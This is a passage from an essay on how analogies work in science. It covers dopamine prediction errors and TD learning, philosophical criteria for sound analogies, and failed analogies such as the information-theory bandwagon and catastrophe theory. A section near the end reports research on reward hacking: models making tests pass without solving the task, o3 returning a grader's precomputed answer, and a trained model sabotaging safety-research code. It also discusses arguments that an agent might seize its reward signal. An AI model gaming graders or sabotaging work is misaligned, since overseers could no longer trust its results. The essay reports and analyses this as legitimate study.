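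The anatomy of the dopamine neurons made the mapping more plausible. A prediction error is a single number that has to reach every place where predictions are made, and these neurons receive signals from many regions and send their output to many others. The same signal could also guide actions, as in the pole-balancing program.

This time reinforcement learning was the source and the brain was the target. It supplied something close to a formal template, because Montague and his colleagues could use the equation without assuming that a brain resembles a computer in any other way. Barto told Communications of the ACM that the connection is "really obvious when you see the data", and it was obvious to people who knew the algorithm, including Barto and the others who published similar interpretations in 1995.

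The hypothesis also led to candidate inferences that experimenters could test. In monkeys, Schultz's group used blocking, where an established predictor of reward prevents learning about a new stimulus. As the review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes, dopamine neurons did not react when no reward followed the blocked stimulus, but they fired when one did. A second test used a stimulus that the monkeys had learned predicted no reward. The neurons did not pause when no reward came, and they fired a strong burst when one came unexpectedly. In both tests, the neurons responded to the difference between the reward and the prediction.

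### Triggering the neurons

Recordings can't show whether a signal causes learning or merely accompanies it. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013) by creating an artificial prediction error in rats. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on through an optical fiber.

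Over about two weeks, the rats learned that a sound meant sugar water was available at a port. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. Blocking should have kept the rats from learning much about the light. In one group, the laser activated dopamine neurons with 20 pulses over one second each time sugar arrived. A second group got the same stimulation between trials. A third got the laser at the same times as the first, but those rats' neurons lacked the gene that made them respond to it.

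The researchers then presented the light without sugar or laser. On the first trial, rats from the first group spent more time at the port during the light than rats from either control group. An artificial burst had produced learning that blocking would normally prevent. But the effect was brief. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

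A second experiment gave clearer results. After rats had learned to expect sugar at a sound, the researchers withheld the sugar and stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons when it was due. These rats kept going to the port more than the controls did, and still did so the next day without stimulation.

Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation just made the sugar more enjoyable. They paired the stimulation with one of two flavors of sugar water, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavor. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, but it doesn't show what the rats had learned about the light. They may have come to value it, as the TD rule implies, or they may have learned that it goes with sugar. The time they spent at the port doesn't distinguish between these.

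*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments in which researchers triggered dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues. The rats associated the cues with whatever came next, even if it was another cue with no value, but the cues did not acquire value themselves. This result is hard to reconcile with the simple TD rule, in which the error changes only values.

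Evidence from the same year supports the TD rule on a different point. In the TD account, the burst at a cue is itself an error, so it should teach the animal about anything that came before the cue. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, suppressed that burst in rats. This prevented second-order conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov had shown with his black square, but left blocking intact. If the burst were the prediction itself, suppressing it should have weakened blocking.

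### A range of predictions

The ordinary TD rule learns only the average of the possible rewards, so it gives the same value to a guaranteed reward of 5 and an even chance of 1 or 9. In the 2010s, artificial intelligence researchers developed distributional reinforcement learning, which learns about the whole range of possible rewards.

One way to represent how uncertain a reward is is to use several predictors that weigh good and bad surprises differently. If the reward is equally likely to be 1 or 9, a predictor that weighs both kinds of surprise equally settles at 5. One that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles at 7, where 3 × (9 − 7) equals 7 − 1. One that gives bad surprises three times the weight of good ones settles at 3. If the reward is always 5, all three settle at 5, so the spread of their predictions shows how uncertain the reward is.

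Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this arrangement in recordings from the ventral tegmental area of mice. In one task, the mice received rewards of seven sizes at random. In the example, a reward of 5 gives an error of −2 for the predictor at 7 and +2 for the predictor at 3, so neurons of this kind should switch from pausing to firing at different reward sizes, and the recorded neurons did. Neurons that responded relatively more to positive errors than to negative ones also tended to switch at larger rewards. This correlation is the best evidence for the arrangement, because random differences between neurons would not produce it. The researchers could also estimate the range of rewards from the neurons' responses.

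*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* points out that these findings do not explain how the neurons come to weigh errors differently, and proposes a mechanism. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a similar variety of predictions among 610 neurons at the front of the brain in two monkeys. If the interpretation is right, neuroscience has borrowed from reinforcement learning a second time, taking an idea from engineering work that was not meant to explain animals.

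### Looking back from the reward

Jeong and colleagues made a more radical proposal in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). They argued that dopamine does not signal reward prediction errors at all, and that animals learn by looking back. A TD learner that sees a light estimates how much reward will follow, whereas an animal in Jeong's model that receives a reward works out what came before it more often than chance would explain. In this model, called ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine signals whether an event's causes are worth learning.

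Each time a light appears, it leaves a memory trace that fades. The model keeps one running average of the trace's strength when rewards arrive and another of its strength at all times. It subtracts the second from the first to calculate the light's association with reward. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.1, the light is much more common just before rewards than in general, and the association is 0.7. If lights and rewards were unrelated, the averages would be about the same and the association would be near 0. The model also adjusts for what earlier events already explain, so a reward that follows a familiar cue produces little dopamine. It can therefore reproduce Schultz's patterns too.

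Jeong and colleagues devised eight tests for which the two theories predict different results. In all eight, and in every animal, they found that dopamine release fit ANCCR and conflicted with the TD account.

Defenders of prediction errors replied with experiments of their own. Qian and colleagues first taught animals that a cue predicts reward, then weakened the connection by adding extra rewards at other times. Some animals got the extra rewards without warning, others after a second cue. In the TD account, unannounced rewards raise the value of being in the experiment, so the original cue adds less to it. Announced rewards raise that value less, because the second cue predicts them. If one instead looks back from each extra reward to what came before it, both kinds are equally unrelated to the original cue. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards weakened the connection more,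 as the TD account implies.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends ANCCR against this result by suggesting that animals treat two cues that lead to the same reward as partly the same cue. If they do, some cue precedes every reward in the announced condition, which would protect the original association. This is possible, but it is an extra assumption, much like the one that early juice ends the wait. Experimenters could test it by checking whether animals that stop responding to one cue also respond less to the other.

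### Time scales and actions

The two accounts also differ on how the time between rewards affects learning. In ANCCR, how fast a memory fades depends on the usual interval between rewards, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) explains, so animals should learn more from each reward when rewards are farther apart. Dennis Burke and colleagues found this in mice, which needed about a tenth as many rewards to learn when the rewards came ten times farther apart. The mice therefore learned about as much per hour either way. The simple TD rule does not explain this, because it corrects a fixed fraction of the error on each trial.

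Timing may also explain an old anomaly. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine in rats rises steadily as the animals approach a reward they fully expect. If γ is 0.9 and the values on the way to the reward are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, every TD error is zero, so there should be no rise. A TD model can produce a rise if the values climb more steeply. With values of 0.5, 0.7 and 1, the errors are 0.13 and then 0.2. But *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that the rise in mice depended on the time between trials, appearing when that time was short.

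Other recent findings extend the idea of prediction errors rather than reject it. In 2025, Paul Masset and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice discount delayed rewards at different rates, as if each had its own discount factor, γ. With only one discount factor, a small reward soon and a large one later can have the same value, but comparing their values under several discount factors can distinguish them.

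Some dopamine signals may have nothing to do with reward. In *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, Bogacz (2020) proposed that one group of dopamine neurons signals the difference between the action an animal chooses and the one it would take by habit. Learning from this error makes a repeated action habitual, whether or not it brings a reward. In 2025, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported such an action prediction error in mice learning to respond to sounds. They found it at the tail of the striatum, which lies deep in the brain and receives much of the dopamine neurons' output.

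### What the match proves

In 2019, Barto considered it almost universally accepted that bursts of dopamine activity convey reward prediction errors. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, still count the resemblance between dopamine activity and these errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. But they think the field is probably moving to a new theory that will either greatly improve the TD account or replace it. The classical pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. Many other dopamine neurons behave differently. Even the 1997 article reported the responses it described in only 55 to 80 percent of the neurons.

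Dudhabhate and Costa also observe that dopamine signals mostly follow the simple TD model in tasks that model can solve. The conflicts with the model appear in other tasks, such as those where animals learn how neutral events are connected. Tolman's followers had cited learning without reward as evidence against the law of effect, and it is now among the strongest objections to the dopamine hypothesis. One response is to keep the prediction error but extend it beyond value to other predictions, such as which reward will come or which event will follow another.

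The original match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Sutton designed the TD rule partly to fit data on conditioning, including blocking. Any brain that shows blocking must somehow treat expected and unexpected rewards differently, so finding cells that do this is not fully independent evidence for the rule.

But the behavior did not determine how the brain had to do the learning. A brain could produce the same learning with separate cells for rewards and predictions, and compare the two only at the connections that change. The dogs' salivation did not require a single group of cells to carry the finished error, or to fire at the light and pause at the exact time of a missing reward. Barto stresses that he and Sutton worked in "total absence of any knowledge" about how dopamine neurons behave. The TD rule dates from the early 1980s, about a decade before Schultz's decisive recordings,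 so it could not have been adjusted to fit them.

The recordings are evidence that the brain computes something like a TD error, at least in some pathways and simple tasks. They don't show that it uses the TD algorithm, since a different calculation, such as ANCCR, can produce similar signals.

The hypothesis that dopamine signals errors in reward prediction has been useful even where it may be wrong, because it is precise enough to test. It has also given psychiatrists new ideas about illness, including addiction. Learning ordinarily stops once the brain predicts a reward accurately. But if cocaine raises dopamine directly, the brain might register a positive error, as if the reward were larger than predicted, after every dose, however well it predicts the drug. The value it assigns to the drug would then keep rising. Researchers still dispute whether addiction works this way.

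None of this directly supports Klopf's conjecture about pleasure-seeking neurons, in which each cell's reward is its own incoming excitation. Dopamine neurons instead broadcast a signal to many cells. Barto sees some encouragement in a 2018 experiment by Vivek Athalye and colleagues, who monitored groups of neurons in mice and triggered dopamine whenever the groups produced a chosen pattern of activity. The pattern became more frequent, as the law of effect would imply if it applied to neurons. But the change could have come from the network as a whole, without any single neuron following the law.

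## How can a sound analogy be told from a misleading one?

Schultz's group could check the analogy between temporal-difference (TD) learning and dopamine neurons by recording from more neurons. Until an analogy is tested, a false inference from it can look as good as a true one. Galileo saw depressions on the moon that resembled the earth's seas, but they hold no water. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that sound waves travel through air and water waves through water, and inferred that light waves must also have a medium, which they called the ether. Physicists gave up the ether only after Einstein introduced relativity.

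Neither counting similarities nor applying Gentner's systematicity principle separates sound analogies from misleading ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an argument that simple organisms might live on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars today matches Antarctica more systematically than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does, because it is also frozen. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

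### Hesse's conditions

In 1966, Mary Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable argument by analogy in science. First, the source and target must share properties that people could observe without a theory, as echoes resemble reflections. Second, in the source, these shared properties must be causally related to the feature the investigator wants to carry over. Third, the target must not lack any of the source's essential properties or causal relations, where "essential" roughly means closely causally related to the shared properties.

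These conditions exclude some good arguments. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including color, a crooked path and noise. He predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attract electricity. He was right, although he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction. Hesse's demand for observable similarities would also exclude Thomson's comparison of heat with electrostatics, which was based on equations.

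Whether a difference between two things undermines an analogy depends on which inference someone wants to draw. Hesse thought the analogy between heat and a fluid became unacceptable once physicists found that heat is not conserved, but Carnot's conclusion that temperature limits the work of an engine survived that discovery.

The causal condition also admits bad arguments. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton points out that many famous failed analogies satisfy it. For example, water is causally connected with seas, and a medium with the waves it carries.

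### Bartha's articulation model

The philosopher Paul Bartha looks first at how features are connected within the source, rather than at how closely the source resembles the target. His articulation model has two main conditions. The investigator must state a clear link in the source between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over, and there must be reason to think the same kind of link could hold in the target. The link may be a cause, a proof or a statistical correlation, so Franklin's argument qualifies.

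In Bartha's mathematical example, the square is known to have the largest area among rectangles with the same perimeter. By analogy, the cube should have the largest volume among boxes with the same surface area. For rectangles, the link between equal sides and largest area is a proof. If the sides are a and b, fixing the perimeter fixes a + b, and two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product, here the area ab, when they are equal.

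A box with edges a, b and c has a surface area of 2(ab + bc + ca), so fixing the surface area fixes the sum ab + bc + ca. The product of those three terms is the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum, like two, have their largest product when they are equal. The crucial step in the proof for rectangles therefore also works for boxes, and the conjecture that a cube has the largest volume is true. Boxes and rectangles differ in many other ways, but the proof doesn't depend on those differences.

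Norton admires the model but doubts that anyone can complete it. The model has four kinds of link, two stages of assessment and, for one kind of link, five factors to consider. The user still has to weigh them by intuition at crucial moments.

### Norton's facts

Norton argues that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. A particular fact true of both systems justifies each inference, and scientists discover whether that fact holds by investigating the systems.

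He reconstructs Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of a waxing moon, grow, and join the advancing bright edge. The fact that these patterns are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, as on earth, licenses the analogy. Given that fact, Galileo needed only geometry to infer the mountains and their height. He noted that some peaks light up a twentieth of the moon's diameter away from the edge. If the moon's radius is 1,000 miles, that distance is 100 miles, and the peak's height is √(1,000² + 100²) − 1,000, or about 5 miles. Galileo rounded down and gave four. The earth is only a convenient example, and Galileo could just as well have thought of a face turning toward a lantern, where the light reaches the tip of the nose first.

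Norton's account also explains how an analogy can succeed for one purpose and fail for another. In the 1930s, physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds the nucleus together, while the electric charge of its protons pushes it apart. In this model, a nucleus can't hold together if the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, exceeds about 42. For the common form of uranium, this ratio is 92²/238, or about 36, which is close enough to the limit to make fission likely.

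The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences between liquid drops and atomic nuclei. One difference is that the particles in a nucleus obey quantum mechanics, while the molecules in a drop move classically. They then calculated what the model implied and compared it with experiments, instead of weighing the two lists against each other. The experiments agreed well with the model's limit for fission but poorly with its predicted energy levels.

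In the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, Bartha objects that Norton's account is of little use when the shared fact is what the investigator is trying to establish. Telling the investigator to find the licensing fact then amounts to telling them to find out whether they are right. Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, calls the account minimalist. The objection is fair, but the two positions are compatible, because Norton describes the evidence that would answer the questions Bartha supplies for use before the evidence is in.

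### The step from animals to machines

Sutton's analogy suggested that a machine could learn from delayed rewards by treating a rise in its own predictions of reward as a reward. Hesse's causal condition supports this inference, because experiments had shown that delay harms an animal's learning less when regular stimuli fill the wait. But in Hull's theory, food reinforces behavior because it reduces a drive such as hunger, and a program has no drives. This difference looks essential by Hesse's standard, because the link between drive reduction and reinforcement is causal and closely tied to the similarities. Someone who applied Hesse's conditions strictly would probably have rejected the analogy, which became one of the most productive in artificial intelligence.

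On Bartha's model, a program's lack of hunger matters only if the link being carried over depends on hunger. Here the link is that the noise of a food dispenser becomes rewarding because food follows it. Hunger explains why the food is rewarding in the first place, but this later step doesn't depend on it. The step requires a learner that meets situations in order, predicts what comes next and can change its predictions. A program can do all of this, so the inference was worth trying. The analogy would not support the conclusion that a program will respond less to reward after receiving a lot of it, because in animals that effect does depend on hunger.

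Norton would look for a fact that covers both the rat and the program. Bellman's equation provides one, because it relates the value of a situation to the value of the next. If two successive predictions don't fit this relation, there is an error, whether the rat or the program made them. Watkins and Dayan used this fact to prove that Q-learning with a table converges. Their proof no longer needed the comparison with animals, much as Galileo's argument no longer needs the comparison with the earth. But it came in 1992, about a decade after the TD rule. Norton's test therefore explains well why the analogy worked, though it would have been less help to Sutton when he was deciding whether to pursue it.

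### Information theory and the bandwagon

In 1948, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published a theory of communication that measures information in bits. A choice between two equally likely messages carries one bit, and a choice among eight carries three. In general, if the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per message is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

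Shannon's measure of information ignores what messages mean, because a telephone line has to carry any message a caller might send. Shannon also proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a transmission rate below which a sender can make errors as rare as desired by using long enough codes.

Other fields took up information theory quickly. A 1953 bibliography already had about 800 entries, and in 1955 the chairman of the radio engineers' information theory group asked members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon responded in 1956 with an editorial, "The Bandwagon". Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes his judgment that the subject had "certainly been sold, if not oversold", and that it was not necessarily relevant to psychology or economics. Shannon expected some of its ideas to be useful in other fields, but he wrote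 that researchers would have to establish this by forming and testing hypotheses, not by translating words into a new field. For example, they would need experiments to find out whether people ever behave like an ideal decoder.

The psychologist George Miller reported the results of such experiments the same year. Listeners asked to identify tones by pitch could reliably distinguish only about six, or roughly 2.5 bits, however many tones the experimenter used. For this task, a person does resemble a channel with a fixed capacity. The analogy fails for memory, where the limit is on the number of items rather than the number of bits. After one hearing, people can repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits, but also about five words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, which carry about 50.

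Bartha's requirement that the link be stated would have stopped much of the bandwagon early. Shannon's theorem applies when the possible messages have known probabilities and the sender and receiver have agreed on a code. Nobody can list the possible messages in a company's internal discussions, let alone their probabilities. An author who had borrowed only the word "information" would have had no link to state. Hesse's ban on essential differences would also have excluded conclusions about what people understand, because Shannon's theory leaves out meaning. But neither condition would have shown in advance that the analogy works differently for pitch and for memory. Showing that took the kind of experiment Norton and Shannon both recommend.

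### Catastrophe theory

The French mathematician René Thom developed catastrophe theory in the 1960s to describe how gradual changes in conditions can produce sudden jumps. He considered systems that settle wherever some smooth quantity is at a minimum, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. Under Thom's theorem, the jumps in such a system typically take one of seven basic forms if no more than four conditions control it.

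Christopher Zeeman, a British mathematician, applied the theory to subjects from frightened dogs to prison riots. With C. A. Isnard he proposed a model of war, in which the level of military action, x, depends on the threat a nation faces, a, and the cost of acting, b. The form of jump that he used most, the cusp, has the equation

x³ − bx = a

Each quantity is measured from some midpoint, so it can be negative. When b is 0, action (x) rises smoothly with threat (a). When b is 3, action stays low until threat reaches 2, then jumps from −1 to 2. If threat then falls, action stays high until threat reaches −2, then drops from 1 to −2. In this model, a nation that is slow to enter a costly war is therefore also slow to leave it.

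Part of the problem was that this sounds plausible. Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked such models in *Nature* in 1977, arguing that enthusiasts had greatly exaggerated what the theory had achieved in biology and the social sciences. *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) takes the war model as its main example and argues that many models of this kind only restate that jumps occur, rest on ambiguous or far-fetched hypotheses, and get no real support from Thom's theorem. Letters to *Nature* pointed out what *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* describes as "many errors, misquotations etc." in the 1977 article.

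The theorem guarantees less than the war model requires. *Catastrophe Theory*, an encyclopedia article, explains that social scientists often overlooked two of its limits. The theorem is local, so it describes the system only near one point. It also allows the modeler to change the coordinates, so even near that point a and b may be complicated mixtures of threat and cost. A government therefore can't use the theorem to predict how far military action will jump, or at what level of threat.

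Bartha's model would have exposed this, because the link in the source is a theorem and one can check its assumptions one by one. The first assumption is that the system minimizes something, and nobody had shown that a nation deciding on war does so. Norton would ask for measurements, for example of whether nations leave wars at a lower level of threat than they enter them. That would need a scale for threat, which the model of war didn't provide. Hesse would have rejected the analogy at once for being purely formal, but she would have rejected for the same reason the successful uses of the mathematics in physics and engineering, where researchers had precise data.

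Some economists think their profession overreacted against catastrophe theory. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, asks whether it discarded useful ideas along with the flawed ones. In 1974, Zeeman had modeled stock market crashes with two kinds of traders, those who follow trends and those who study what companies are worth. Economists later built many models on that distinction, mostly without Thom's theorem, so part of a faulty analogy was useful, as with Carnot's engine.

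### The missing failures

Most failed analogies leave less of a record than catastrophe theory did. A physicist who tries an idea from biology and finds it doesn't help usually doesn't publish the attempt. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* that the published record in general is biased toward positive results. Historians of science narrow that record further, because they have more reason to write about Darwin's pigeons than about a comparison that failed.

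This bias makes criteria look better than they are. Suppose scientists try 100 analogies, of which 10 succeed, and 9 of the 10 successes involve a causal link. Someone who studies only the successes will conclude that a causal link is an excellent sign. But if 81 of the 90 failures also involve one, an analogy has a 10 percent chance of success with or without a causal link. These numbers are invented, but Norton's examples of the ether and the lunar seas show why the failures need checking.

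Logic textbooks warn against false analogies with examples that readers already know to be false. As Norton says, such a warning would hardly have helped a physicist who believed in the ether. Results may also seem to confirm a misleading analogy if it guides which data researchers collect and how they describe them.

### Does a trained system want its reward?

The word "reward" came into machine learning from the study of animals, and researchers still disagree about how much of its original meaning it kept. A hungry rat wants food, and food also strengthens whatever the rat did to get it, but the law of effect concerns only the strengthening.

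In July 2022, Alexander Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend), published an essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that many people wrongly expect a system trained by reinforcement learning to want reward. His argument rests on how common training methods work. In the simplest version, after the system takes action a in state s and receives reward R, the training program changes the network by

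Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s, and α is the learning rate. ∇ gives the direction of change in θ that makes the action more probable, and R only sets how far to move in that direction. The network need not receive R as an input or represent it.

Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a bin. On Turner's account, training strengthens whatever processes in its network led it to do so. Those processes might amount to an interest in trash, an interest in bins, or just a set of habits. If the robot has never seized control of its reward signal, training has never strengthened that behavior. A robot intelligent enough to foresee the effects might avoid seizing control, as a person may avoid heroin for fear of wanting nothing else.

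In Bartha's terms, Turner had found a critical difference between the source, a rat, and the target, a neural network. The rat was hungry before the experiment began, and training taught it how to get food it already wanted, but an untrained network has no existing desire that the reward satisfies.

Turner did not rule out a system coming to aim at reward, and other researchers thought this likely. Ajeya Cotra argued the same month that a system that understands its own training can score higher by working out what its graders will approve than by doing what they intended, so training would favor systems that aim at the grade. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued, also in 2022, that an advanced agent planning ahead would be uncertain whether its reward depends on the task or on the reward signal. It would have reason to test this, and eventually to take control of the signal.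 Their argument concerns agents that plan to maximize predicted reward, whereas Turner mainly discussed methods that adjust a network directly.

By 2025, language models trained by reinforcement learning were exploiting their graders. In March, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that, while training on programming tasks, wrote out plans to make the tests pass without solving the problem. In June, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to speed up a program and instead found the answer that the grading code had already computed and returned it. When METR asked the model ten times whether such behavior was what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

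These results count against anyone who took Turner to mean that trained systems won't pursue their grades. They don't show that he was wrong about the mechanism, because training may have rewarded similar tricks and so strengthened them. An experiment that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025 bears more directly on the mechanism. They trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and it learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging code for safety research. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. Rewarding the same tricks had produced systems with different tendencies, so, as Turner had argued, the reward signal alone didn't determine what the system came to pursue.

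### A record with a rejection test

Some 2026 proposals from work on using AI in research would make people state this kind of disagreement before they rely on an analogy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that language models can produce attractive connections between almost any two concepts. It recommends checking candidate analogies for formal structure and causal plausibility, and testing them on new evidence. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) sets rules for deciding whether one paper really draws an analogy from another, and much of the information theory bandwagon would have failed them. Using a tool or dataset unchanged doesn't count, and a potential analogy counts only if there is a specific route from the source's contribution to a difficulty in the target.

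Yao and colleagues go further and treat each proposed transfer between fields as a scientific claim that could be false. Their research system, BLAZE, keeps a record for each one, called a Transfer Object, with five entries. For the claim that a system trained with reward will want reward, the entries might be:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption from the source field | An animal trained with food wants food, and will use new ways of getting it |
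| Mapping to the target | Food corresponds to the reward signal, and the animal to the trained system |
| Mismatch between concepts | The animal was hungry before training, but the network had no aims, and the reward may not be among its inputs |
| Evidence needed in the target field | Behavior where a high grade and the intended task come apart, with a record of which tricks training had rewarded |
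| Rejection test | Offer the system a new and easy way to raise its grade, unlike any that training rewarded, and make sure it knows about it. Reject the claim if the system regularly passes it up |

Experts from both fields decide whether the concepts match and what evidence would be enough. Agreement among AI agents can't settle either question, and a transfer remains provisional until the experts accept a test or reject the proposal. Yao and colleagues say they have not yet established that the procedure makes transfer between fields reliable. The procedure also depends on someone knowing what the system has already learned. METR's results can't serve as the rejection test in the table, because outsiders don't know which tricks OpenAI's training rewarded.

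## Do scientists use distant analogies, and can they be trained to?

A rejection test is useful only once someone has an analogy to test, and finding one can be the hardest part. Psychologists have studied this step mostly with a puzzle devised by Karl Duncker. A patient has a malignant stomach tumor, and the doctor can't operate. Strong rays would destroy the tumor, but also the healthy tissue they pass through. Weak rays would harm neither. How can the doctor use rays to destroy the tumor but spare the healthy tissue? One answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions, so that together they are strong only at the tumor.

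### The general and the doctor

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with a similar solution. A general wants to capture a fortress in the center of a country. Roads lead out from it in all directions, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they reach the fortress together. In one experiment, students could reread the story and knew that it might contain hints. Of these, 76 percent thought of sending rays from several directions, compared with 8 percent of students who had read no story.

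The two problems don't match perfectly. The mines threaten the general's own army, whereas the rays threaten healthy tissue. The medical problem also doesn't mention that many paths lead to the tumor, so students had to work that out. A story that matched less closely helped less. When the general split up his troops only to put on a parade that the whole country could see, 49 percent of readers solved the medical problem.

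In another experiment, students memorized three stories, including the one about the fortress, for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried the radiation problem. Of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Only 3 of the 15 students without a hint solved it, and their comments suggest that perhaps just one of them had used the story. The two groups remembered the story equally well, so the students without a hint knew a useful story but didn't notice that it applied.

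*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives typical figures for experiments of this kind. About 10 percent of students solve the problem without a story, 30 percent after reading one, and 75 percent after a hint to use it. This suggests only about 20 percent notice the analogy unaided. Even that may be too high, because the students met the story and the problem in the same session and could have guessed they were connected.

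People notice a closer source much more often. Holyoak and Koh tested students whose psychology textbook explained the radiation problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students were asked how to repair the filament of a sealed lightbulb with a laser when a beam strong enough to do it would break the glass. Without any hint, 81 percent suggested using several weak lasers, compared with 10 percent of students who had other textbooks. Holyoak and Koh propose that each feature two situations share helps people recall the earlier one, and a laser has much more in common with X-rays than an army does. Superficial differences matter less once someone has pointed out the source.

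People often miss distant analogies even when the source is a story they know and care about, rather than one about an invented general. *Analogy Generation in Science Experts and Novices* (Goldwater, Gentner and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino that used popular films the subjects had seen many times. Subjects used a film's solution in 70 percent of trials when a new problem resembled the film in both plot and superficial details, but in only 15 percent when just the underlying plot matched.

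### Sixteen laboratory meetings

If students miss an analogy that they read about minutes earlier, it is hard to see how scientists find analogies in other disciplines. To investigate, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, which he describes in *How scientists think*. He relied mainly on recordings of their weekly meetings, where scientists did much of their reasoning aloud as they presented new results and questioned one another.

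Dunbar found 99 analogies in 16 meetings, counting a comparison only if the speaker used it to explain or change a concept. The source and target came from the same organism in 40 of the analogies and from different organisms in 57. Only two had a source outside biology. In one of these, a scientist compared a chance result from a method of copying DNA to a monkey typing Shakespeare. Both distant analogies served to explain something to colleagues, and neither helped to form a hypothesis.

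The scientists did use analogies to form hypotheses in 23 of the 99 cases, but always from within biology. Someone studying a gene in the malaria parasite might learn that clams have a similar gene, and guess that the two do the same job. Molecular biologists can find such genes by searching a database for similar sequences. Of the 57 analogies between organisms, 31 came from similarities in sequence. Most of the analogies within one organism drew on a particular earlier experiment, often from the same laboratory.

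The group made a discovery at one of the meetings. A postdoctoral researcher had expected one type of immune cell to enter only the heart and another only the joints, but had found both types in both places. Using analogies between diseases in humans, rabbits and hamsters, the group concluded that one mechanism lets the cells into an organ and another starts the disease there. Dunbar asked the researcher one week, one month, three months and nine months later how the discovery had come about. The researcher never mentioned the analogies from the meeting, or that others had done part of the reasoning.

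Dunbar compares these analogies to scaffolding, which builders take down when they finish. His result is a reason to be cautious about Watkins's and Barto's recollections, which go back decades rather than months. It also suggests that memoirs could exaggerate the importance of distant analogies, since scientists may forget the many small comparisons that helped their work and remember only a striking one that they have repeated in lectures.

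### Analogies added afterwards

Saner and Schunn (1999), in *Analogies Out of the Blue*, tested this idea by comparing laboratory meetings with formal talks. They recorded five meetings of two psychology research groups and three talks by established researchers, all in the same department. They reasoned that meetings deal with work in progress, whereas talks present largely finished work. They found 67 analogies, 37 in the meetings and 30 in the talks.

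Distant analogies made up roughly a fifth of all analogies in each setting, but speakers in the two settings used them differently. Saner and Schunn distinguished analogies that a speaker only mentioned from those that supported a point or led to a further inference.

| | Laboratory meetings | Formal talks |
|---|---|---|
| Distant analogies | 7 | 7 |
| Distant analogies used in reasoning | 0 | 5 |
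| Share of analogies within psychology used in reasoning | 33% | 35% |

Saner and Schunn suggest that scientists often add distant analogies after a discovery, to explain it or persuade others. Historians who rely on lectures and memoirs could then mistake a teaching aid for the origin of an idea. Dunbar mentions two famous cases where this may have happened. Some historians argue that the solar system played no part in Rutherford's discovery of the structure of the atom, and that August Kekulé did not get the ring structure of benzene from a vision of a snake biting its tail.

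The difference between the meetings and the talks is unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce a split as uneven as 0 of 7 against 5 of 7 only about 2 percent of the time if setting made no difference. But the speakers, and usually the topics, were different in the two settings. Saner and Schunn also did not follow any project from its first meeting to its final talk, so they can't tell whether the speakers added their analogies late or had relied on them from the start. They also counted comparisons with everyday life as distant, although these don't borrow a theory from another science. For example, one speaker explained that the goal of being a helpful person is never finished, since nobody opens a door for someone and then moves on to the next goal.

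### Kepler, Maxwell and the founding of fields

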